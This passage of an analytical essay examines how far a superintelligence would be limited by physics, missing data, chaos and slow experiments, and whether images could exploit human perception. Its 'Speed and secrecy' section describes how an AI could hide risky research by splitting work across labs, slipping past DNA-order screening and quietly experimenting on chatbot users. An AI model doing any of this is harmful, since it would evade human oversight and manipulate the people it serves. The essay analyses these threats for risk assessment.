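Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, stress that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. They list six kinds of limit:

| Kind of limit | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, Landauer's minimum, Bremermann's limit and the Bekenstein bound |
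| Real time | Nobody can speed up an experiment that must run in the physical world |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are out of reach with finite space and energy, and building anything takes time |
| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements limit prediction and control |
| Complexity theory | Some problems need impractical amounts of computing |
| Logic | No program can answer every mathematical question, such as whether any given program will ever stop |

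But they admit that these limits "do not easily allow for making predictions" about particular feats, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain, or restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times.

Physical limits are too loose to settle questions such as whether ageing can be cured. A cure would not need signals faster than light or 10⁵⁰ operations per second, and no general law requires animals to age. The hydra, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, seems to live for years in the laboratory without becoming more likely to die. That doesn't show people could do the same, since a hydra constantly replaces its cells and has no brain to preserve. Whether they could depends on the details of human biology.

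Limits from complexity theory usually concern the worst case. For example, finding the shortest route through many cities probably becomes unmanageable in general as the number of cities grows. Yet in 2006 mathematicians solved one case with 85,900 stops and proved that no shorter route exists. Genewein and colleagues argue that approximate solutions also often need far less computing than the worst-case bounds suggest. Logical limits are similar. No program can tell for every other program whether it will stop, but a programmer can often tell for a particular one.

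In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, Roberts takes the argument from limits to an extreme by estimating how many AI chips could be added to a computer before it collapsed into a black hole under its own mass. His estimate is about 10³⁷, compared with the roughly 10,000 that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. By his figures for the size and weight of a chip, 10³⁷ chips would fill a ball reaching from the Sun to beyond Mars.

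Roberts, a physicist who works on AI, uses the calculation to argue against people who imagine an AI with unlimited computing power and conclude that it could do anything logically possible. He then asks whether any of the powers they fear would be possible with 10³⁷ chips but impossible with 10³⁶, and gives no example. He thinks the limits probably don't matter to somebody who regards AI as a very powerful technology rather than a god. His argument rules out infinite power, but few people's worries depend on that.

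### Exploratory engineering

Physical limits show what no machine could do, while exploratory engineering uses known physics and cautious assumptions to show that a machine nobody can build yet would work. The engineer Eric Drexler developed the method most fully in *Nanosystems* (1992). In a passage that Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*, Drexler describes it as studying "the timeless implications of known physical law" and gives Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets as an example. Feynman used similar reasoning in his cautious estimate of how small the world's books could be made.

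*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) describes the rules Drexler set himself. Drexler uses no new scientific principles and chooses designs he can analyse with confidence, even if others would probably perform better. For example, he describes computers made of tiny sliding rods because he can calculate how a rod moves more reliably than how electrons behave in circuits that small. He leaves wide safety margins for errors in his models. When he is unsure whether a design would work, he rejects it, because wrongly accepting a design would undermine his conclusion, while wrongly rejecting one only makes the conclusion weaker than it could be. He mostly avoids saying how to build the machines and does not predict when anyone will.

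The effect of heat on a tiny mechanical arm shows how the margins work. The arm's tip always vibrates, and its typical displacement is

*σ* = √(*kT*/*k*ₛ)

where *k*ₛ is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wanders by about 0.02 nanometres. If it has to place a molecule to within 0.1 nanometres, heat will make it miss about once in a million tries. An arm a hundred times softer would wander by 0.2 nanometres, more than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms, and would miss most of the time. This is one reason why Drexler wants to build with diamond and similar materials, which are very stiff.

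The conclusions of exploratory engineering depend on having thought of everything important, a weakness that Kyle Stanford also finds in scientists who eliminate rival theories. A designer can allow for errors in a calculation, but not for a process that nobody thought to calculate. Rintamaki says that later researchers found more sources of friction in nanoscale mechanical computers than Drexler had expected, and that this friction made the computers less efficient. He also doubts Drexler's assumption that faults would become apparent quickly.

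### The dispute over molecular manufacturing

Drexler's main conclusion in *Nanosystems* is that people could build factories that make large objects by guiding molecules into place with machinery, a process he calls molecular manufacturing. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that investigated the idea, lists the performance he claims:

- Machines would position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres.
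- Each device would carry out more than a million operations per second.
- A factory would assemble a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours.
- Production systems could double the amount of manufacturing equipment in the same time.
- Logic gates would release less than 10⁻²¹ joules each time they switched.

The energy figure for logic gates is below Landauer's minimum at room temperature, so it is possible only for steps that don't erase information. The doubling time is the most alarming claim. With enough power and raw material, one kilogram of equipment that doubled every 10,000 seconds would become about 400 kilograms in a day.

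A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A single device placing a million atoms per second would need more than a trillion years to assemble it, so the factory would need an immense number of devices working at once. Drexler plans for them to make tiny parts, which successively larger machines would join into bigger parts. Rintamaki finds the claims about positioning and speed reasonable, but leaves the one-kilogram claim undecided because nobody is close to testing this kind of assembly. He rejects outright the claim that Drexler's motors could keep their power density at large scales. At that density, about 170 cubic metres of motors would handle as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

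Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In a 2001 article, he raised the "fat fingers" objection that controlling a reaction means controlling around ten atoms at once, and there is no room for that many manipulators. His "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom would stick to the manipulator and could not be released. Drexler answered that the process would not need a finger for every atom, and that researchers had already moved single atoms.

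In his final exchange with Smalley, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Drexler pointed to enzymes and ribosomes, which build complicated molecules without fingers. Smalley replied that these work in water, and that a factory relying on them could not make materials like steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said that his factories would use no enzymes and would work without water. That answers Smalley's point about materials, but it also loses part of the support Drexler drew from biology, because no living thing builds diamond in a vacuum.

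Experiments have since weakened the "sticky fingers" objection. In 2003 a Japanese group used the tip of an atomic force microscope to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put them back, at 78 kelvin. Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the debate and considers this experiment one of the most important in the field. But it involved one atom at a time on a flat surface. Rintamaki divides progress toward molecular manufacturing into five steps. The first is moving atoms mechanically, and the next is building a three-dimensional structure this way, followed by a motor, a machine that assembles other machines, and finally an object large enough to see. By his account, only the first step had been achieved by 2024.

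In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed Drexler's proposal in four pages of a longer report that Congress had requested. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee identified no specific technical flaw in his calculations but did not accept them as a reliable basis for predictions. It concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency that such factories could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it recommended funding experiments. The committee did not refute Drexler, but a four-page review that reports no errors is only weak evidence that there are none.

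Richard Jones, the physicist who wrote *Soft Machines* (2004), objects more to Drexler's style of engineering than to the idea of molecular machines. He argues that at the molecular scale everything shakes constantly and surfaces stick together. Living cells make use of these effects, since their floppy proteins fold and find their partners through random motion, but Drexler's rigid machines would have to resist them. Jones also points out that the surfaces of very small particles tend to rearrange themselves, and that a factory would have to let in raw materials while keeping out every stray molecule. Rintamaki replies that Drexler's *Nanosystems* already deals rigorously with several of the criticisms in *Soft Machines*, including vibration and error correction. That still leaves open how to make the first rigid machine, and Jones told Open Philanthropy that he doubted soft machines could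 be used to build hard ones.

Cells are proof that molecular machinery can copy itself quickly from simple ingredients. In bacteria, a ribosome reads instructions and joins about 20 amino acids per second, with roughly one mistake in several thousand. Under good conditions, the bacterium *E. coli* copies itself in about 20 minutes, much faster than Drexler's factory would. But Rintamaki doubts that biology proves much about Drexler's factories, because cells use very different materials in very different surroundings.

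The forum post *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that the danger would be nearly the same even if diamond machinery is impossible, because an AI might redesign living things to build power stations and chip factories, or use robotic factories that copy themselves. One commenter cites as evidence animals that can double their numbers in one to three days. Another objects that this evidence falls well short of the claim, because insects can't merge into large machines or do skilled industrial work. A third points out that a machine shop can make most of the parts for another machine shop, but not the electronics, and guesses that making those parts would take about five years. These alternatives make the general danger depend less on whether Drexler is right, but each needs its own evidence about speed.

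### Possible, but perhaps not soon

Even if Drexler is right about what physics permits, his method reveals little about how long it would take to achieve. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson fully accepts that physics allows this kind of manufacturing. But he guesses that people had made only 10 to 30 per cent of the necessary progress in the 27 years after Drexler's first book, which suggested another one to three centuries at the same rate. He compares expecting a sudden arrival, as Drexler does, to hikers hoping that a helicopter will carry them to a distant valley. A reader replied that the estimate assumes human minds will do the work, and that advanced machine intelligence could make progress much faster.

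The speedup depends partly on what an AI could calculate. Rintamaki writes that studying the book's chapters on molecular models made him less convinced by stories of an AI solving these problems purely by computation. As with superconductors, exact calculations are impractical for large structures, and engineers must check their approximations against experiments. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* suggests that chip production could also cause a delay. The first superintelligence would have to run on ordinary chips, and might not be clever enough to design molecular factories until it had many more, which could take years to make.

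Progress on diamond-like materials has been discouraging. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle spent years studying how to build with them, and published a theoretical set of tools for doing so in 2008. Rintamaki knows of no public experiment that has directly followed up on it. Another commenter on the forum post, who has watched the field since the 1990s, says the project gradually stopped because diamond surfaces were so hard to work with. He still thinks a superintelligence might succeed, but suspects it would find a better route than Drexler's.

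Open Philanthropy asked five people who knew the field how soon dangerous forms of the technology might arrive. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a researcher who had worked with him, thought it might take as little as a decade if people invested heavily and agreed on a plan. The other three expected it to take longer. All five thought someone watching the field closely would be extremely unlikely to be caught by surprise, unless the work happened in a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They were interviewed about a decade ago and were considering human researchers. An AI that worked much faster could leave observers less time to notice, though it would still have to complete the same remaining laboratory steps.

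## What intelligence cannot find out without data and experiment

Before an AI could use a mechanism nobody knows about, it would have to find out that the mechanism works. It might do this quickly and without anyone noticing if thinking alone were enough, but experiments would require equipment, materials and time.

### The falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that intelligent minds can infer a lot from very little data. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one each second as seen from Earth. Over about seven weeks, the changes encode 4,194,304 bits. Scientists eventually work out that the bits form a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Another picture arrives every ten years. By the fifth, people can predict roughly what the next will look like, because they have inferred much of the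 physics of the senders' world.

Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. Three frames are the fewest that can show acceleration, since two frames give only one speed.

Yudkowsky accepts that data limit what anyone can learn. On average, each new bit can rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so twenty bits can pick out one possibility from about a million. But a photograph contains millions of bits, and the equations of general relativity take far fewer to write down. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, which assigns a starting probability to every theory that a computer program could express, favors shorter programs, and updates the probabilities as data come in. It would need infinite computing power,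 but he uses it to show how far even Einstein fell short of the theoretical limit.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied in 2023 that most of those bits would not help. Someone who knows nothing about the Earth and watches two apples fall side by side sees them move in the same direction, not towards each other. That looks like evidence against Newton's claim that masses attract. The apples do attract each other, but over ten seconds this attraction would move two 100-gram apples half a metre apart by only about a nanometre each. titotal's own figure is about ten times too small, which doesn't affect the argument. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple's gravity pulls on it.

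Many other theories fit the three frames. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. The pull might weaken with the cube of distance instead of the square. To reach Newton's theory, the AI would have to assume there is an unseen object some 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture.

Bayes' rule shows why no amount of thought can choose between theories that predict the same data. For theories *A* and *B* and data *D*,

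P(*A* | *D*)/P(*B* | *D*) = [P(*D* | *A*)/P(*D* | *B*)] × [P(*A*)/P(*B*)]

If both theories make the data equally likely, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. For example, an apple falls about two centimetres in three frames of an ordinary video. Near the Earth, the predictions of general relativity differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion, which is a fraction of the width of an atom over that distance. A webcam can't detect that, so the frames barely change the odds between Newton and Einstein.

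Yudkowsky claims only that the AI would have general relativity on its list of possible theories, and he may be right. Bernhard Riemann worked out the necessary geometry decades before Einstein used it, without any data about gravity. titotal considers this reading and replies that what matters is whether the AI could use the knowledge to achieve anything. An AI with a long list of theories and no way to choose between them doesn't know which machines would work.

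Einstein developed general relativity from much more evidence than a falling apple. He knew that light always travels at the same speed, that heavy and light objects fall equally fast, and that Mercury's orbit drifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers needed many decades of observations to measure that drift.

### What Archimedes lacked

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes a similar argument from history. Archimedes was probably as brilliant as Einstein, yet he did not discover relativity. Luuk imagines a path of 1,000 steps from prehistoric knowledge to relativity, and puts Archimedes at about step 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950. He thinks nobody, however clever, could have gone from step 150 to step 950 in one lifetime, and that a superintelligence would be held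 back in the same way.

Archimedes lacked some things that people later invented by thinking, such as algebraic notation and calculus, and others that required instruments, such as accurate records of the planets' positions and measurements of the speed of light. A mind thousands of times faster than his could perhaps have invented the mathematics, but it still could not have known that light travels at the same speed in every direction, because that does not follow from mathematics alone.

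Luuk accepts that mathematics is an exception and that a superintelligence might reason its way to good theories in physics too. But he says physicists would still have to check them. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and experimenters at CERN found it in 2012. Building a powerful enough machine took most of that time, and an AI would have to build one too.

### When more of the same data doesn't help

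Economists have studied a related problem for decades. Suppose you ask all 1,000 adults in a town whether they support a new bridge. 600 reply, and 330 of those say yes. Support among all adults could be anywhere from 33 per cent, if everyone who didn't reply opposes the bridge, to 73 per cent, if they all favour it. Nothing in the replies can narrow that range. It would be the same in a town ten times as large, with 6,000 replies and 3,300 in favour.

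*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) calls nonresponse in polls an identification problem, meaning one that doesn't shrink as the sample grows. If a share *p* of the people contacted respond and a share *m* of those say yes, true support lies between *pm* and *pm* + (1 − *p*). The width of that range is the share who didn't respond. In a May 2024 poll, 54.4 per cent of respondents preferred Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people contacted had responded. On their own, the data showed only that his support was between 0.7 and 99.4 per cent.

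Pollsters report much narrower ranges because they assume that people who don't respond resemble people who do. A weaker assumption can still be useful. If support among the silent 400 townspeople is within 10 percentage points of support among those who replied, then between 51 and 59 per cent of the town wants the bridge. But you can't tell from the replies whether the assumption is true. Medical trials have the same difficulty, because nobody can observe how a patient who took one drug would have done on another.

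Dominitz and Manski doubt that today's kind of AI will find better assumptions than people do. They also do not accept that simpler theories are more likely to be true, which Solomonoff induction assumes. If they are right, an AI that preferred Newton to Einstein (or the reverse) after three frames would be relying on its own taste. Many scientists would disagree, since simple laws have worked very well in physics. They have worked less well in biology, where evolution has left many arbitrary details.

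The two economists concede that a different kind of intelligence might someday handle uncertainty in a way nobody can now imagine. But in the bridge example, the answer depends on 400 opinions that aren't in the data, so even a cleverer analyst would do better to ask people for them.

### Why small errors limit predictions

Even a complete theory and excellent data may not be enough to predict what will happen. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so that an initial error *δ*₀ becomes about *δ*₀e^(*λt*) after a time *t*. The number *λ*, called the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast the errors grow. If you can tolerate an error of size *a*, your predictions are good until

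*t* = (1/*λ*) ln(*a*/*δ*₀)

Because of the logarithm, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about 6.9/*λ*, however good the measurements were already. If errors double every day, that is ten more days, and another ten days would take another thousandfold improvement. Weather is even harder to predict, because very small disturbances in the air grow faster than large ones. Detailed forecasts are useful for about ten days, and meteorologists think the limit is around two weeks.

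Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, imagines a ball bouncing without friction between three round posts, each 2 centimetres in radius (*R*) and 5 centimetres from the others (*L*). If the ball arrives a small distance *d* off its expected path, its angle of impact on the curved surface changes by at least *d*/*R*. The bounce doubles this difference, so by the time the ball reaches the next post, it is off course by at least 2*Ld*/*R*, or five times as much as before.

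Suppose you know the ball's position to within 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. After 12 bounces, the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres, and you can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next post. With a good camera, accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, you can predict about three bounces. Measuring the position a million times more precisely, down to the scale of atoms, lets you predict fewer than nine more bounces.

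Because a pinball is so heavy, quantum mechanics would allow someone to know its position perhaps ten million times more precisely than the atomic scale, which Heninger gives as the limit. The extra precision would extend the prediction by only about ten bounces, so his conclusion hardly changes, and a superintelligence with perfect instruments still could not predict the thirtieth bounce.

Chaos limits prediction less when *λ* is small. The orbits of the planets are chaotic, but errors in predicting them take about five million years to grow by a factor of e (roughly 2.7), so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's calculation, notes that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic motion even when they can't predict the motion itself. For example, next July in London will almost certainly be warmer than January,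 though nobody knows whether it will rain on a given day. These examples don't show whether similar limits apply to human events.

### Steering without predicting

Good pinball players do much better than chance. Heninger explains that they catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still, and aim for a ramp that brings it back, so they avoid the chaotic part of the table. A commenter on a forum copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replied that control usually works this way, because it is foolish to get into situations that require genius.

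*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if unpredictable systems made planning impossible, people couldn't plan either, yet they have built cities in places with unpredictable weather. It also points out that people can control some chaotic systems. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but shaking its pivot rapidly can hold it upright.

An agent that can keep measuring and correcting needs to predict only as far ahead as its next correction. In Heninger's game, a machine that could locate the ball to a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce would never be off by much more than half a millimetre. Chaos can also reduce the force needed to steer, because a tiny push has a large effect later. In the early 1980s, for example, NASA used small thruster burns and several passes by the Moon to send an old satellite, ISEE-3, to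 a comet that was not part of its original mission.

So chaos is a poor argument that a superintelligence would be harmless, but it does restrict how one could act. Steering a chaotic process requires sensors and some way to intervene for as long as the process lasts. An AI that could send only a single message, and never see what happened next, would have to choose a plan that didn't depend on how a chaotic process turned out.

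### Using other people's experiments

In Yudkowsky's story, people conquer the senders' world by getting onto its internet and reading its physics papers, not just by thinking about pictures. They learn more from the senders' experiments than the senders had. A real AI would start in that position, with access to millions of scientific papers and large public databases.

Existing papers can contain discoveries that nobody has noticed. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, connected two groups of papers that hardly anyone had cited together. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go cold and white, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment. He found the idea by reading, but doctors had to test it on patients to find out whether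 it worked. A small clinical trial published in 1989 gave it some support.

AlphaFold 2 shows how much an AI can extract from old experiments. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures, which laboratories had taken about fifty years to measure. It has since predicted more than 200 million. For many proteins, biologists now look up a predicted structure instead of spending months measuring it. AlphaFold 2 is less accurate on proteins unlike any in its training data, and a structure alone often doesn't reveal what a protein will do in a cell.

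Engineers replace experiments with simulations when they know the equations and have checked their approximations. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, and 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009. Better simulation removed most of the tests but not all, even though the equations of airflow are almost two centuries old. Simulations are least reliable where nobody has checked them, which is also where unknown mechanisms are most likely to be.

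### How fast an AI could run experiments

An AI could also run its own experiments. Google DeepMind researchers list the time physical experiments take as one of the limits on superintelligence, but laboratories have recently become much faster.

In July 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described an automated laboratory for making quantum dots, tiny crystals used in displays. Their earlier system mixed chemicals, waited for the reaction to finish and then measured the result. The new one changes the mixture continuously as it flows through a tube, and measures it every half second. It collects at least ten times as much data in the same time.

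OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger project in February 2026. They connected the AI model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper way to make a protein using the contents of cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reactions, which the laboratory ran in six rounds, though people still had to prepare and load the chemicals. The cost fell to 40 per cent below the previous best. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 took three rounds, over two months, to beat the record.

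Running thousands of reactions at once is far more than a person could manage, but GPT-5 still had to wait for each round to finish before it could learn from the results. More robots can reduce the number of rounds by running more experiments in parallel, but this can require far more experiments in total. Suppose a project needs six successive decisions, each with ten options, and each depends on the result of the last. Testing one decision at a time takes 60 experiments in six rounds, while testing every combination in advance takes a million experiments in one round.

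Faster thinking also helps less as it takes up less of the total time. If physical processes account for a share *w* of a project and an AI does everything else *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

times faster. When a quarter of the time goes on waiting for cells to grow or chemicals to react, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only four times as fast.

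Luuk builds a similar assumption into a computer simulation of research. An investigator with intelligence *β*, a number between 0 and 1, picks the best available hypothesis with probability *β* and otherwise picks at random. If a share *r* of the hypotheses are useful, the chance of testing a useful one is *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. When one in ten is useful, an investigator with *β* = 0.9 finds useful ones about five times as fast as one with *β* = 0.1. An investigator who always chose the best hypothesis still needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one.

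These results illustrate the argument for an experimental bottleneck but are not evidence for it, because Luuk assumed that a test takes equally long no matter who designs it. A clever investigator may find a quicker test. In the 1990s, for example, regulators began to approve HIV drugs on the basis that the drugs reduced the amount of virus in the blood, without waiting to see whether patients lived longer.

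Quick tests can mislead, however. Doctors used to give certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were a warning sign. Heartbeat measurements could not show how the drugs affected survival. When a trial in the late 1980s counted deaths, patients on two of the drugs were more than twice as likely to die as patients on a placebo.

How much experiments can be sped up therefore depends on the question. Many chemical reactions finish in seconds, and the quantum-dot laboratory shows that a tenfold gain is possible in such work. Cell experiments take days. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse announced that Robin, its system of AI agents, had proposed a glaucoma drug as a treatment for a common cause of blindness. People did the bench work, tests on cells looked promising, and the whole project took about two and a half months. Finding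 out whether the drug saves anyone's sight means treating patients and watching them for a year or more. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, says it typically takes days to weeks to make a new compound, weeks to months to test whether it is toxic, and years to run clinical trials.

### Speed and secrecy

An AI that needed experiments to find a new material or biological mechanism would probably take weeks at least, and often months or years. It would also leave traces such as orders, payments and deliveries, because somebody would have to sell it chemicals, rent it a laboratory or do physical work for it. The fastest methods are also the easiest to notice, because testing a million combinations at once takes far more equipment than testing sixty in sequence, so an AI trying to stay hidden would have to work more slowly.

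Traces help only if somebody understands them. A commercial laboratory that runs thousands of reactions for a customer may not know what the reactions are for, and an AI could divide its work among several laboratories so that each saw only a part that looked harmless. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of known dangerous sequences, but the list would not include sequences that exploit a mechanism nobody knows about.

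The delay is also much shorter, as Luuk acknowledges, for mechanisms that an AI can test on a computer. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can try millions of inputs on a private copy without the program's owner seeing anything. Hardware can be nearly as easy to test. Adrian Thompson's search for a circuit that could distinguish two tones used a single chip on a bench and took two to three weeks, mostly because each design needed about five seconds of testing. An AI that could reconfigure chips in its own data centre could run thousands of such tests in parallel without buying anything.

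Experiments on people could be quick and cheap too. A popular chatbot has many millions of conversations a day, and it could vary its wording and see within seconds how each person responds. The company running it might record every conversation, but the experiments would look much like ordinary use.

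## Whether unusual stimuli could exploit the human brain

Cheap experiments on people would be most useful to an AI if the human brain has weaknesses that psychologists haven't found. The strongest version of this idea is that some image, sound or sequence of events would affect a person in a way that no psychologist would predict, even after examining the stimulus. In David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", for example, people die when they look at a certain computer-generated picture. Such stimuli would work without persuading anyone, unlike conversation and argument, which work through their meaning.

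### Why the brain might have hidden weaknesses

People who believe unusual stimuli could exploit the human brain usually argue that the brain is too complicated for anyone to predict all its responses. They add that evolution never tested the brain against inputs designed by a machine, and that past discoveries about it were often surprising.

The brain is complicated, and people have tried very few of the possible inputs. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If each can take 256 values, the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. Someone who moves their eyes three times a second takes in only about five billion views in eighty years. Because the brain has some 86 billion neurons, nobody can calculate how it would respond to all the remaining images, just as nobody can calculate the properties of every possible material.

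But this shows only that people don't know how the brain would respond, not that it is vulnerable. Nearly all of those images look like television static, and people respond to one patch of static much as they do to another. A complicated system can also be hard to disturb, because its parts compensate for one another's errors.

Brains evolved facing some inputs that were shaped to deceive them. Some orchids look and smell enough like female insects that males try to mate with them, and people have always deceived each other. However, no orchid could copy an insect's nervous system and run millions of trials on the copy. Animals can also respond more strongly to artificial stimuli than to natural ones. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that herring gull chicks, which peck at a parent's bill to get food, peck even more at a thin red rod with white bands. The rod triggers a response the chicks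 already have, but someone who had only seen gulls might not think to try it.

Specialists would probably have doubted at least one known visual effect before it was discovered. In 1965 the psychologist Celeste McCollough reported that after people look at coloured stripes for a few minutes, they see faint colours on black and white stripes, and that the colours depend on which way the stripes run. Later experimenters found that the effect can last for weeks. Ordinary afterimages fade within a minute or so, so psychologists had little reason to expect this. The effect is harmless, and the best-known illusions change what people see or hear without giving anyone control over what they do next.

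### The 1997 cartoon broadcast

Some stimuli cause serious harm. In December 1997 an episode of the Japanese cartoon *Pokémon* included a few seconds of rapidly alternating red and blue flashes, and hundreds of children went to hospital. *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* reports that 685 had seizures. It was the first seizure for 76 per cent of the people affected, according to *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*.

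The broadcast shows that a picture on a screen can disable people who didn't know they were vulnerable. But doctors had been using flickering light to provoke epileptic activity since the 1940s. *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society* (Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri, 2026) notes that researchers had described the main features of television-induced seizures by the 1970s. In 1993, three viewers in Britain had seizures while watching a commercial. The cartoon's makers evidently didn't see the danger, but a neurologist who watched the scene beforehand could have warned them.

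Doctors learned something new about a known mechanism from the broadcast. *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures*, a review of earlier research, describes a 1998 study suggesting that some apparently healthy young people have a hidden sensitivity to coloured flicker, even when it is fairly dim.

The number of victims also fits estimates of how rare the condition is. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* cites a common estimate that 1 in 4,000 people have it, though between 0.3 and 8 per cent of people may show unusual brain activity in response to flashing lights. If four million children were watching, about 1,000 of them would have had the condition.

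Because doctors understood the cause, regulators could limit how fast and how much of a television picture may flash. Seizures linked to television then became less common in Japan, *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* reports. (Music can also trigger seizures, but only in perhaps one person in ten million.)

Causing seizures would help an attacker disable people, but it wouldn't make them obey instructions. In experiments on subtler effects, researchers have tried to change what people see or choose.

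### Images designed to fool machines

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered to make a computer misclassify it. In a well-known example, an altered photograph of a panda still looks like a panda to people, but an image-recognition network labels it a gibbon. To make such an image, a program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's answer, then makes the changes that push the answer in the desired direction.

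*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether images altered to fool neural networks also mislead people. The researchers altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, because an image that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also blurred the networks' input to imitate the human eye. Each of 38 people then saw pictures for about a fifteenth of a second and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

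People made more mistakes with the altered pictures than with control pictures that had the same alteration flipped upside down. When neither label was right, as with an aeroplane altered to make the networks more likely to label it a dog, people chose the intended label more often than chance. But the pictures generally didn't fool people who could look for as long as they liked. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain may correct the mistake when people have more time. Alternatively, they suggest, people may remain vulnerable to other images, which researchers can't find using these networks because the networks lack such connections.

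Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people compared two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given object, such as a cat. In one experiment, the photograph could be of something unrelated, such as an omelette. When the researchers changed each pixel by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255, people in that experiment chose the version that neural networks rated as the better match 52 per cent of the time. A network not used to design the pictures chose it 85.3 per cent of the time. People's bias grew with larger changes, of up to 16 levels, and averaged 5 to 7 percentage points above chance across all sizes.

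The bias is real but small, and participants had little else to base their choice on. They made few mistakes when Veerabadran and colleagues showed them a single altered picture and asked what it was. The team worries that someone could use the same method to make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy, but did not test this. Among a million people choosing at random, a 2-percentage-point bias would change about 20,000 choices, and presumably far fewer if people already had a preference.

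An earlier paper, *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reports that people can often guess which label a machine will give an adversarial image, which suggests that people and machines respond to these images alike. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to people making educated guesses from features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. With better controls, agreement fell to near chance. Many of the images in this earlier work were also obviously strange, unlike the ones Veerabadran's team used.

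### Better models, larger effects

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found a much larger effect with different networks. They trained these "robustified" networks on adversarial images to make them harder to fool, then used them to alter photographs of animals. People recruited online saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories. At the largest alteration size the team focused on, about 90 per cent of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the team aimed for a particular wrong answer, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. Alterations of the same size from an ordinary network had hardly any effect.

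These alterations were larger than Veerabadran's, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 20 levels out of 255, but still much smaller than the typical difference between two natural photographs. The disruption was about the same whether people saw the pictures for 0.1 or 0.8 seconds.

The size of the effect surprised vision researchers, who had thought that changes this small would not alter people's judgments. The effect is less mysterious once someone sees the picture, because the networks had added features that people recognize as belonging to the other animal. A psychologist who examined the picture could probably have predicted the answer. The result is better evidence of an efficient way to use ordinary recognition than of a previously unknown weakness.

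Later work casts doubt on whether robustified networks see as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares four of these networks with 60 people who had to choose between two categories for each image. The networks predicted a person's choices only 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted them 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. Robustified networks can still be used to find some image changes that affect people, as Gaziv and colleagues showed, but they are a poor guide to human vision in general.

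*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) describes a method that creates ambiguous pictures and adjusts its models to individuals, so that two people are likely to give different answers to the same picture. Choosing a picture to suit a particular viewer is a step towards personalized stimuli, although ambiguous pictures themselves are familiar to psychologists.

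### Aiming at particular neurons

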